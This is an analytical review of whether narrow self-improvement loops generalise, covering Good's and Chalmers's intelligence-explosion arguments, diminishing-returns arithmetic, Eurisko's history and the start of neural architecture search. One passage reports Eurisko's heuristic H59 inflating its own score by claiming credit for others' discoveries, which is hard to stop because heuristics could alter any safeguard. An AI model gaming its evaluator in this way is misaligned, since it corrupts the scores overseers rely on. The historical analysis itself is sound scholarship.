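# Narrow self-improvement loops: whether the gains of Eurisko, automated machine learning and self-play spread to general ability

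## What a self-improvement loop is and what a narrow one can show

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one still, and human intelligence would end up far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would be built within the twentieth century.

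A self-improvement loop is a process in which a system's output changes the system, or its successor, so that the next round can do better. Since the 1970s, researchers have built systems around such loops, though on a smaller scale than Good imagined. Eurisko, an early example, wrote its own rules of thumb. Later systems have designed neural networks, learned board games by playing against copies of themselves, and edited the code they run on. Many of these loops produced real gains, but none set off anything like the intelligence explosion he described.

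Some self-improving systems may get better at their one job without getting better at anything else. To check this, one has to know which step of the argument about self-improvement a given loop bears on. Good's version of that argument relies entirely on a single quantity, intelligence.

### From intelligence to capacities

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) began *The Singularity* by restating the argument in Good's own terms. The restatement depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same, intelligence keeps increasing with each generation.

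Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, suggesting that small differences in design ability among humans lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing's efforts led to the computer, while an average person's lead to nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one data point from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns hold up over many rounds. He adds that the example substitutes design ability for intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections seem right about the example, but they leave open whether the thesis is true. Chalmers has no proof of it either. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, he wrote that the success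 of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on either.

Being intelligent is different from being good at design, which is one reason to state the argument without the word "intelligence". Chalmers gives others. Some researchers doubt that any single property should be called intelligence. Even if one should be in humans, it may not extend to machines, and abilities that go together in people, such as calculation and verbal reasoning, may not go together in an artificial system. So he uses two capacities instead. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or to wage war. In his example, G is programming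 ability and H is some specific kind of reasoning.

The formal version needs four definitions. G and H are functions that assign a positive number to each cognitive system, with a higher number for a greater capacity.

- **G′** is the capacity to create systems with G. G′(x) is the highest value of G that any system x could create would have.
- **Strict tracking.** G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). Double G, and H at least doubles.
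- **Loose tracking.** G loosely tracks H if for every level y of H there is some level x of G such that any system with G(a) > x also has H(a) > y. Enough G eventually brings any amount of H, possibly at a terrible exchange rate.
- **Self-amplifying relative to x.** G has this property if G′(x) > G(x), so that x can create something better than itself, and if G strictly tracks G′ in all the systems "downstream" from x, meaning those created through a chain that starts at x and rises in G at each step.

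The argument then has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us (the self-amplification premise).
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us (the correlation premise).

Growth in G follows from the self-amplification premise alone. Let AI₀ be us, and suppose each system builds the best successor it can. Then the ratio δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀) is greater than 1. Because G strictly tracks G′, AI₁'s capacity to create systems with G exceeds ours by at least the same ratio, so AI₂ has at least δ times the G of AI₁. The same reasoning applies to each later system, so after n rounds G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With δ = 1.1, G grows a hundredfold within 49 rounds and a thousandfold within 73.

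Nothing in that derivation mentions H. G could grow a thousandfold while H sat where it started, and no step would break. Only the correlation premise carries H upward, and it does so loosely: Chalmers allows for a case in which a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. (He also argues that G need only track H′, the capacity to create systems with H.)

A self-improving ability stays confined when the self-amplification premise holds and the correlation premise fails. This is quite a strong claim, because loose tracking fails only if there is some level of H that no amount of G guarantees. A finite record can show how far G rose and whether H rose with it, but it can't prove that such a level exists, since H might start to rise at the next doubling of G. Chalmers points out that his premises need to hold only within one type of system, such as a particular family of architectures,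 so a loop that stays confined in one kind of program doesn't refute the argument for all the others.

### Stalling, and growing without spreading

Chalmers sorts the ways his argument could fail by the part they damage. A structural obstacle stops G from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or unable to build anything better than themselves, or the gains might diminish from one generation to the next, which he considers perhaps the most serious of these. A correlation obstacle leaves G free to grow but cuts its link with H, so that a runaway increase in programming ability might bring no increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. (He thinks the likeliest trouble lies elsewhere, with humans or machines choosing not to build the next system. Small experimental loops have little bearing on that.)

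The two failures are evidence about different premises, even though both leave a program that is good at one thing. Suppose a loop raises a program's coding ability by 25% and stops, and its ability to diagnose diseases hasn't moved. The self-amplification premise has failed for that loop. But the result barely tests the correlation premise, under which H rises only once G is large enough, and nobody knows what a hundredfold increase would have done. So a loop that stalls early gives little evidence about whether one that kept going would have stayed narrow.

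If diagnosis had improved after a gain of only 25% in coding, that would have been real evidence that gains spread, but its failure to improve is much weaker evidence that they don't. The best tests of whether gains stay confined are loops that made large gains in their own domain.

Chalmers heard a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. It shows how easily the self-amplification premise can fail. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Defenders of Good's argument have to explain why AI design is different from teaching.

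### How the gains shrink

Whether a self-improvement loop stalls depends on its reinvestment ratio, which is the size of each round's gain divided by the gain of the round before. This ratio can be written as k, a symbol that Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took from nuclear physics. In the uranium pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced through fission. At first, each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out by another six inches, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Yudkowsky says he intends the pile as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy.

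Another of his examples is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code. This usually speeds it up only once, because the new compiler applies the same optimizations and a second pass produces the same output. But if a compiler had so many possible optimizations to search through that it always ran out of time, a faster version would get further through the search and find more.

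Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, so it can do 1.2 times as much searching in the same time. If we assume, unrealistically, that gains are proportional to searching, the next pass yields a compiler 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original, and the pass after that yields one 20% × 1.24 = 24.8% faster. The successive additions are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before, so k = 0.2. They add up to 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25, so the total gain never exceeds 25%.

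Chalmers gives a gentler example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on, so k = 0.5. Each increase applies to an already improved system, so the gains multiply. The product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... approaches about 1.21, which means an endless series of improvements leaves the system about 21% better than it was at the start. The table compares both cases with a loop whose gains stay at 10%, as they would under the proportionality thesis.

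| Total gain after | Compiler (k = 0.2) | Halving gains (k = 0.5) | Steady 10% gains (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 24% | 15.5% | 21% |
| 3 rounds | 24.8% | 18.4% | 33% |
| 10 rounds | 25.0% | 21.3% | 159% |
| Limit | 25% | 21.4% | none |

After two rounds the steady loop is still behind the compiler. A loop's early rounds can make it look better than it is, and the ratio between the first and second gains is more informative than the first gain.

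The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this arithmetic to object to Chalmers that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step, which rules out such a series. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real systems can keep taking steps of that size. Yudkowsky describes one position in the debate, which holds that they can't because most searches have to cover an enormous number of candidates. If each equal step in performance takes a multiple of the previous effort, then work w returns only about log(w). With w = 1,000, the natural logarithm is 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return only slightly, to log(1,006.908), or 6.915. Thorstad offers evidence of diminishing returns from ordinary research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars bought more than forty approved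 drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. This evidence comes from human drug research, so it doesn't determine the value of k for any particular program.

It is hard to measure k in a real system because the size of a gain depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. The steady loop in the table has k = 1 if gains are measured as percentages of the current level, but if they are measured in units of the starting level, each gain is 1.1 times the one before. Test accuracy is an even worse scale because it can't go above 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top, whatever is happening to the underlying ability.

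The value of k also doesn't indicate how long each round takes. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, approaches zero. A loop with sustained gains that takes a year per round could look slower, for quite a while, than one whose gains are dying out but which completes a round every hour.

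### Narrow and general, open and closed

A narrow ability works in one domain, such as chess, while a general ability works across many, including new ones. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to reach hard-to-hit goals in many different areas without wasting computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could steer a chess game toward a win but do nothing else. Generality comes in degrees, and a program that plays every board game is more general than Deep Blue but less general than a human engineer.

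Transfer means better performance on tasks that the loop did not train on or score, and it is how one detects that a system's ability is becoming more general. The evaluator does the scoring, and it might be the result of a game or a suite of software tests. If the evaluator is a set of coding tests and the system gets better at them, the loop is working as intended, but this is not transfer. A better score in algebra would be transfer. So would a better score in a programming language that the loop never used, but this would be weaker evidence that general ability had improved, because the task is much closer to what the loop trained on.

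Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, use the word "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In a closed loop, the improver also gets better and then carries out the next improvement. In an open loop, the improver stays fixed while its products get better, as a factory might make better cars without becoming a better factory. Liu, Feng and colleagues warn that a steady run of improving agents does not establish that the ability to make further improvements has increased. This matters for Chalmers's argument because G has to feed back into G′, and an open loop can run for years without testing whether it does.

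Writers disagree about how much of this counts as "recursive self-improvement". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the term for systems that get "better at getting better", and knew of no working example at the time. He classes ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which tune a program toward a fixed target, as plain self-improvement. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon stall. The looser definition suits a study of actual systems better, because the strict one excludes loops that stall and so makes it hard to learn from failures.

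Five questions, put to every case, keep these issues apart:

1. **What improved?** It might be a set of rules, a network design, the play of a game or the code of an agent. The answer fixes what G is.
2. **Did the improved thing do the improving?** If it didn't, the loop was open, and its results bear only weakly on self-amplification.
3. **How did the gains shrink?** The pattern matters, and so does the cause. The loop may have exhausted its search space, meaning the set of candidates it could produce, or the evaluator may have stopped separating good candidates from better ones.
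4. **What transferred?** An answer needs a test outside the loop's own scoring. Where nobody ran one, "it failed to generalize" is a guess.
5. **How much did humans contribute?** People may have chosen the evaluator, thrown out bad candidates or restarted the system when it got stuck. The more of that they did, the less of the gain belongs to the loop.

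## Eurisko: a program that wrote its own rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on Eurisko in 1976 because his previous program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had stopped producing good results. AM, which he had written for his doctorate, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new mathematical concepts. Lenat had written all of the heuristics himself, and AM couldn't add to them. Eurisko could write new heuristics, including some for finding other heuristics, so it could use the ones it had improved to make the next improvement.

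### Why AM ran down

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as lists and unions, and 243 heuristics for proposing and judging new concepts, but no theorem to prove. It kept an agenda of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the tasks with the best reasons (Lenat, 1982, *The Nature of Heuristics*).

AM reached the idea of number in a few steps. It tested random pairs of sets for equality and found that almost none were equal. One of its heuristics was to try a looser test when a test nearly always failed. AM's definition of equality was a short Lisp program that compared the first elements of two lists and then applied itself to the rest of each list. Another heuristic loosened the definition by deleting one of these two parts. Without the comparison of first elements, the program checked only whether the lists had the same length.

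A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for an operation that would make any two lists of the same length identical. Replacing every element with the symbol T does this. A list of five Ts can stand for the number 5, but Lenat himself named these lists "numbers", as Haase (1986) notes in *Discovery Systems*, an MIT report on rebuilding Lenat's programs.

From there AM went on to addition, multiplication and divisors, and then to the primes, which are the numbers with exactly two divisors. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. In its longest run, which took an hour of processor time, it defined about 200 new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable.

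After that, its concepts got worse. For example, it defined numbers that are both odd and even, though no such numbers exist. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Lenat first attributed AM's floundering to its having heuristics for sets when it was now working on numbers. The only heuristics it could apply to pairs of primes were those for sets, a concept several definitions further back. When he added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM soon began to flounder there too. Adding heuristics for geometry delayed this but didn't prevent it.

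By 1983 Lenat had another explanation. *EURISKO*, his main paper on the later program, argues that AM was exploring short Lisp programs. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short program that defines one useful concept often produces a definition of another. If you replace "set" with "list" in the two-line test for a set of sets, you get a test for a list of lists. But AM built new concepts out of old ones, and its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. A small change to code that long usually produces nonsense. Seen this way, Lenat wrote, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked".

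### Heuristics that a program can edit

Lenat's original plan for Eurisko was to treat heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. If AM's heuristics could modify mathematical concepts, they might be able to modify each other.

The results were terrible "time after time", as he put it. Each heuristic had an IF part, which tested whether it applied, and a THEN part, which carried out the action. Many of these parts ran to more than a page of Lisp. AM had started with short definitions, but here the editing operations worked on huge blocks of code from the start, and nearly everything they produced was useless or harmful.

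It took about six years to fix this. Lenat broke up the IF and THEN parts into many smaller slots, each for one kind of test or action. Many heuristics, for instance, ended by printing something, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing instructions into it, and left out the details they all shared. He did the same for other kinds of code until no general IF or THEN slot remained. The average amount of code per slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce valid heuristics again. Because each slot held code of a known kind, with a known purpose and a typical running time, a program could also change the code without working out what it was for.

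Eurisko stored everything as "units", which were named sets of slots. Each concept, heuristic and type of slot had its own unit. The table shows part of the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that Eurisko played.

| Slot | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Defensive weapon, offensive weapon, physical game object | The categories the gun belongs to |
| AttackInfo | EnergyGunAttackInfo | Another unit, with the gun's chances of hitting |
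| Worth | 100, down from 500 | How useful the gun is on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, down from 500 | How useful the unit has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |

Worth scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The gun's Worth fell because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to be immune to it. Its MyWorth fell because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and had gained little from them.

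Eurisko chose what to do next with three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had its own agenda, because Lenat wanted the program to stay with a subject through its dull stretches instead of making superficial discoveries in many. The middle loop chose a task from the agenda, such as finding examples of prime palindromes. The inner loop chose heuristics that might help with the task and ran them. Eurisko then recorded how long everything had taken and what new units it had produced, and later heuristics could use these records.

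Since heuristics were units too, they could operate on each other. One heuristic was to try to generalize any operation that had succeeded many times. It could apply to multiplication or to another heuristic.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game that is part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Players follow more than a hundred pages of rules to design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, then fight each other. The design usually decides the battle, and tactics hardly matter. There are far too many designs to search one by one. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet can combine up to 100 of them.

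Lenat added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand, from armor and missiles to the idea of playing a game. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Most players would bring a similar fleet to the tournament. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that about twenty "behemoths" was the best possible fleet.

Eurisko simulated battles between variants of the fleet, which it at first produced by random changes. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several rules, any of which would have favored the winner. It checked the rules against earlier battles and, if more than one survived, designed new fleets to tell them apart. The surviving rules then restricted the next round of changes. This closed the loop, at least within the game, because what the program learned about fleets guided its search for better ones. Johnson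 puts the number at about 10,000 battles, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes. Lenat gives a total of 1,300 hours of processor time.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armor and many small weapons. In a typical battle against twenty large ships, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5, which left 81 against 15. The second exchange left 70 against 11, and the fourth left 46 against 1.

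The fleet also included one tiny, very agile ship that hardly any normal weapon could hit. Eurisko had found this idea by accident, when a lifeboat in an otherwise awful fleet survived round after round. It then designed a ship to destroy such lifeboats in case an opponent brought one, but none did.

In July 1981 Lenat took the fleet to the national tournament in San Mateo, California. He had never played the game, but the fleet won all six rounds. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if his fleet were losing, he could leave the unhittable ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs and start the battle again, as often as he liked. That opponent resigned too. Another player had designed a similar but less extreme fleet, which came second.

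The organizers banned the repair of damaged ships for 1982. Eurisko produced a new fleet of very fast ships with no armor and won again. According to Johnson, the organizers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time, and he did not enter again.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. He reviewed Eurisko's work after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He threw out heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded ones he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours, that would come to about a hundred reviews. By his account, Eurisko came up with all of the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most, while he recognized the importance of the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. The 60/40 split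 is only his impression. Checking it would require a run without his reviews, and he doesn't report one.

Lenat said openly that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wrote that these findings were "not fundamental rules for fleet and ship design" and that few of them would apply to real navies.

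Eurisko could hardly have learned about real warfare, because the rulebook was the evaluator and nothing in the loop rewarded such knowledge. Lenat (1983) illustrates the general point with physics in a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. A program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's laws may rediscover those laws, but it will never find relativity, because the simulator doesn't include it.

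### Eurisko's work on itself

Designing fleets improved Eurisko's knowledge of fleets. Its attempts to improve its own heuristics matter more to the argument about self-improvement, and their results were modest.

Lenat describes an episode in which a heuristic labeled H12 had succeeded many times, so the rule about generalizing successful operations applied to it. Eurisko made a more general version by replacing an AND with an OR in the quick test of whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's IF slot, and another was never to generalize that kind of quick test. Eurisko gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The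 first became permanent, along with a variant of the second.

So Eurisko could learn from a failed attempt at self-improvement to avoid one kind of bad edit in later attempts. But even a long list of such lessons would not be enough to identify good edits.

Another heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited until they saw how it worked. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat eventually created a small protected layer that the rest of the system couldn't modify. The scores were therefore meaningful only if part of the program stayed outside the self-improvement loop.

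Eurisko also wrote a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also rewrite its control structure, the loops that chose topics and tasks, so he stored it as units the program could modify. This made it easier for Eurisko to explain what it was doing and to detect infinite loops, but its attempts to modify the control code "always resulted in bugs". Lenat attributed this to Eurisko's poor command of programming and poor models of learning.

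Eurisko's edits to other parts of its code did slightly better. In Lisp, EQ is a fast test of whether two things are the same object, and EQUAL is a slower test of whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried adding an EQ test to the front of EQUAL. This surprised Lenat by making EQUAL faster, which was due to a bug in that version of Lisp. Eurisko then replaced EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code. Most of the replacements introduced errors, but a few were improvements. Lenat concluded that almost any random change to a large program breaks something. Eurisko succeeded at programming only where he had already divided the code into small slots.

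He gives the best figures for mathematics. Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts and 50 heuristics, which Lenat and two colleagues had condensed from AM's 243 and which covered most of what those had done. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand concepts, 200 of which proved interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot. One heuristic was that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it's usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko had learned this from the difference between multiplying numbers, which is quick, and finding all their factors, which is slow.

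That is one valuable heuristic for every 45 hours of computing. None of the 11 was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already exhausted these fields, or that he had represented them too rigidly. He gave only totals for the run, so we can't tell whether the later heuristics came faster than the earlier ones. If they had, a total of only 11 would be surprising.

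### What carried over

The clearest case of transfer was from one year's Traveller rules to the next. In 1981 Eurisko found a general heuristic for fleet design, which was to choose a solution that is nearly but not quite extreme. For instance, the winning fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and its ships' agility was just above the minimum. The 1982 rules made many of the 1981 designs illegal or useless, but the heuristic still worked. It quickly led to a ship with practically no defense, which had a key role in the 1982 fleet.

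The earlier learning also seems to have sped up the later search. The organizers published the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the tournament, and Lenat told Johnson that in the first year this would not have been enough time for Eurisko to find a winning fleet. This is the best evidence that one of Eurisko's gains made the next one easier. It isn't conclusive, because Lenat had also learned about the game, and the concepts he had added by hand were already in place. The transfer was also between two versions of the same game.

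Lenat gave Eurisko some general ideas about games, such as material and position, and general strategies such as the feint and the trap. He had based them on chess and bridge, and didn't know the rules of Go. Eurisko applied the strategies to Go and found specialized versions of them, although it never played very well. This shows that a person can write down game concepts that work in more than one game, but not that anything Eurisko had learned from fleets made it better at a game as different as Go.

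Eurisko worked in many fields, including chip design and simulated evolution, and in that sense it was much more general than a chess program. But Lenat had to prepare each field by hand, with the 146 concepts for Traveller, for example, and units for 200 Lisp functions. Apart from Traveller, he thought its best results were in three-dimensional chips, where human experts hadn't yet worked out rules of thumb. Heuristics about symmetry led it to a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. The search took about ten times as long as the one for fleets, and only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided early on that the program should work with conduction paths instead of individual charge carriers. Lenat mentions no heuristic that Eurisko learned from fleets and then used on chips.

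There's no sign that Eurisko's own gains spread beyond the field where it made them. Since those gains were small, this is weak evidence about whether larger ones would have spread.

### Explanations for the slowdown

In his 1983 papers, Lenat wrote that his attempts with Eurisko had met with more and more success and that he would now concentrate on chips. But no runaway improvement followed, and he and others have offered several reasons.

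The best-supported explanation is representation. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983) traces AM's success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and the trouble with new heuristics to the lack of a similar fit between Lisp and heuristics. Searching by small edits works if good ideas are a small edit apart, which depends on how the program represents them. Lenat had in effect tested this when he changed the representation by splitting up the IF and THEN slots but kept the old editing operations. He then started getting valid heuristics. It was a loose test, spread over six years in which he changed other things too, and he published no success rates from before and after. He also conceded that it was circular to explain Eurisko's results with principles drawn from those same results.

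Even if Lenat and Brown are right, a good representation doesn't stay good. AM's representation fitted well until the program's concepts grew. Eurisko would have had to keep inventing new slots. It did, adding about one for every seven heuristics, but it still found nothing powerful in set theory or number theory.

Haase thought that their diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The first version of his own program, Cyrano, closely copied Eurisko's design and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He concluded that to build on its own discoveries, a program needs to produce concepts in a form that its heuristics can use again. In a second paper with the main title *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) calls this closing the "cycle of discovery". One of AM's heuristics did this well. If some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, it defined the overlap as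 a new concept. The overlap was a concept like any other, so the same heuristic could be applied to it.

CANONIZE did this badly because it could recognize only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting their elements. It gave AM numbers by turning lists into rows of identical Ts, but that left no structure for it to recognize, so AM couldn't repeat the step and never used CANONIZE again.

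This explains AM's decline more precisely than a general mismatch between language and subject. It is less clear whether the explanation fits Eurisko as well, since Haase's detailed examples of failure come from AM. He did doubt Lenat's original hope that heuristics about heuristics could keep the whole system consistent, and thought the design had to guarantee consistency from the start. He still wanted such heuristics for choosing which discoveries to pursue. Cyrano was supposed to test these ideas, but in 1987 it was unfinished, and Haase wrote that it hadn't advanced far enough to show how to choose among possible new abstractions.

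Lenat came to think that the problem was a shortage of general knowledge. According to the Eurisko reference page on LessWrong, an online forum, the need to enter so many concepts and heuristics for every new field led him to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts and concepts with software that draws inferences from them. The amount of hand-coding behind each of Eurisko's projects supports this view. The Traveller result is harder to reconcile with it, because Lenat wrote in 1983 that Eurisko did well there thanks to its "absence of common sense knowledge", which left it with few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. More general knowledge would probably have made it easier to start Eurisko on a new subject, but it's less obvious that Eurisko would then have kept making discoveries. When Lenat gave AM extra knowledge about geometry, it still ran down, only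 later.

Yudkowsky, who once called Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, says that its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements, meaning that k was below 1. He attributes this to a lack of "insight", by which he means the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Eurisko's changes to itself were either blind or made by simple rules. The claim about k is probably true, though Lenat didn't publish the figures needed to calculate it. The claim about insight is harder to assess. The H12 episode did produce an abstract lesson, though a very small one. And without some way to measure insight apart from the results, saying that Eurisko lacked it means little more than saying that it slowed down.

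### How far the record can be trusted

These explanations depend almost entirely on Lenat's own descriptions of his programs, which other researchers complained about early on. In *AM*, a paper about the earlier program, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used that program as an example of research with impressive performance but obscure techniques. In their introduction (reprint edited by Partridge, 1990), they warn that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail, in which case the program's success does not support the theory.

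Lenat accepted many of their specific points. For example, the 243 heuristics in his thesis came to about 150 in the code, because he had merged some into larger blocks. He insisted that he had described the control structure accurately, but said he should have explained the rules more fully. This matters for the dispute about why AM worked. If some rules were large and complicated, more of the mathematics may have come from Lenat's code, and less from lucky edits to short definitions, than his papers suggest.

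Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase, by contrast, praised Lenat for going back to a failed program at a time when AI researchers usually moved on. Both have a point, because Lenat did go back, but he built a new program instead of removing parts of the old one to see which mattered.

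Lenat never released Eurisko's code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post calling on readers to rebuild the program, complained that Lenat's papers didn't make even the main loop clear and said that, as far as its author knew, nobody had seriously tried to confirm the results. The post overlooks Haase, who had used Eurisko for some hours at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and had copied much of its design. But he reproduced AM's mathematics, so his work doesn't confirm the Traveller fleets or the heuristics about heuristics.

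After Lenat died in August 2023, the source code of both AM and Eurisko turned up in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory. LessWrong's page reports the discovery but no results from running the code, so it hasn't yet settled any of the disagreements about why Eurisko slowed down. Someone could now run Eurisko without a person removing bad heuristics every morning, and count how many good ones it finds in its first hundred hours and in its fifth hundred.

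## Neural architecture search: machine-designed neural networks

Nobody managed to separate Eurisko's share of the work from Lenat's. Researchers who automate neural network design have made more progress on this problem because they can rerun a search without its clever part and see how much worse the results are.

A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photo, through layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in those calculations, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right. Before training starts, someone has to choose the architecture: how many layers there are, what each one computes, and how they connect. Neural architecture search automates this choice. It is a branch of automated machine learning (AutoML), the use of software to choose or design parts of a machine-learning system. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues,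 2023) traces it back to the late 1980s, though few people paid attention until 2016.

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in an earlier survey also called *Neural Architecture Search*, divide a search into three parts:

- **The search space** is the set of architectures that the program can produce. Common ones hold anywhere from a few thousand candidates to more than 10²⁰.
- **The search strategy** decides which candidate to try next. It can be as simple as picking at random.
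- **The performance estimate** is the evaluator. The most direct method is to train each candidate and test it on data it hasn't seen.

The program looks for the architecture a that minimizes L_val(w\*(a), a), its error on the unseen data, where w\*(a) is the set of weights that minimizes its error on the training data. Each step of the search therefore includes an entire training run, which is why the early searches needed so much computation. People choose all three parts. Their knowledge of good designs makes the search easier, but as Elsken and colleagues point out, it can also rule out really new ones.

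### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller was a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard type of network for handling sequences, and it described an architecture as a list of choices. For each layer, it chose the number, height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), with four options for each. It also chose which earlier layers to take input from. The filter choices alone allow 64 versions of each layer and about 10²⁷ networks of 15 layers.

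Each round of the search had four steps:

1. The controller sampled an architecture, one choice at a time.
2. The program built this "child network" and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories.
3. It tested the child on 5,000 other images. The reward R was the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing widens the gaps near the top: going from 90% to 95% accuracy raises the reward from 0.729 to 0.857.
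4. It adjusted the controller's weights in proportion to (R − b) × ∇log P for each choice, where P is the probability the controller had given that choice and b is a moving average of earlier results. If a child beat the average, the choices behind it became more likely.

The search used 800 GPUs at once, each training a different candidate network, and tried 12,800 architectures. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group at Google, reports that the earlier search took 28 days. That is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU.

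The best network the search found had 39 layers and got 4.47% of the test images wrong. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error to 3.65%. They had also fixed the positions of two of the layers, and they tuned the training settings after the search. With this help, the controller roughly matched the best human designers. A comparable human design, a DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and another version of DenseNet had 3.46%.

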